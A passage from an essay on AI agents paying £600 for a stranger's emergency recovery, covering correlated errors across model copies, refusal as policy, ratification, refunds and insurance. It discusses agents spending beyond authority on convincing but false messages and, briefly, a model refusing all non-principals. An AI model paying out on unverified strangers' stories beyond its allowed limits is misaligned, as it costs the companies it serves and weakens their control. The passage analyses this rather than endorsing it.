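A thousand copies of one model are likely to respond to the driver's message much more alike than a thousand transport clerks would. Some clerks would pay, some would call an ambulance and a few would suspect a trick. A clerk who was too generous would cost one company £600. If the model misreads a certain kind of message as an emergency, it will tend to do so wherever such a message arrives, and its developer will in effect have set a spending policy for every company that uses it.

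A court deciding a claim about one payment can sympathize with an agent who faced a hard choice, and excuse an honest mistake. But the developer has to choose how the model will respond to every message that looks the same to it, whether the story is true or false. A payment that seems admirable when the story is true may result from a policy that mostly pays out on false stories.

Copies can also spend too much between them when the emergency is real. If the driver writes to 50 companies and each company's AI agent pays £600 for a recovery truck, they will have spent £30,000 when one truck would have been enough, though no single agent will have exceeded its limit. The agents could avoid most of this waste by asking the recovery firm whether anyone has already booked the job, provided that the firm answers honestly.

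Refusal becomes a policy in the same way. A model trained to ignore anyone who is not its principal would fail every stranded driver who reached it, whereas some clerks at a thousand companies might have made an exception. That is a good reason to require alerts even where the agent may not spend. However, a developer who finds the error in a shared model can correct it everywhere at once, which would not be possible with a thousand clerks.

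### Ratification, refunds and insurance

The manager can repair some of the damage the next morning by adopting the payment as the company's own, which she may be glad to do once she learns that the agent paid to rescue a sick man. For this to work, the agent must tell her plainly what it did and what it did not check. If it reported only "emergency transport cost, £600", she would be approving something she had not understood.

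A manager will readily ratify a payment that saved somebody, which is the kind that least needs ratification, but she has no reason to ratify one for a driver who never existed. Even if she approved every justified payment in the first row of the calculation, about 1,000 unjustified ones would remain. She may also feel forced to approve a successful rescue, because publicly disowning it could look worse than losing the money.

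A manager's approval of one payment should not authorize the agent to make similar payments later. Blycha and colleagues would let software learn from her past decisions, but only to restrict the agent further or make it consult her more often. If she keeps approving the same kind of payment, the software may propose a change to the written terms, but she must agree before the agent's authority grows. Repeated approvals of payments to help strangers could in this way lead to a rescue budget that the company has deliberately chosen.

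A provider could deal with the cases that nobody approves by promising to repay any rescue payment that the customer rejects within, say, seven days. This would move the loss to a business that can study the mistakes and has a reason to reduce them. In the first row, refunding every false alarm would cost about £600,000, or 6p for each of the 10 million tasks.

A refund that arrives a week later leaves the trading company short of money until then, and might not cover the loss from a delivery it had to cancel. It also doesn't make the original payment authorised. If the provider is willing to bear the cost, it would do better to consent to paying for rescues from its own account instead of the customer's.

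Insurance could spread the same 6p across all the companies that chose to join. An insurer would probably require a cap, records and a second source to confirm each emergency, so the policy might improve the agent's behaviour as well as pay for its errors. These errors are harder to insure than employees' mistakes because many agents share the same model. Insurers rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time, but one convincing false message could reach thousands of copies in a single night, and all the claims would arrive together.
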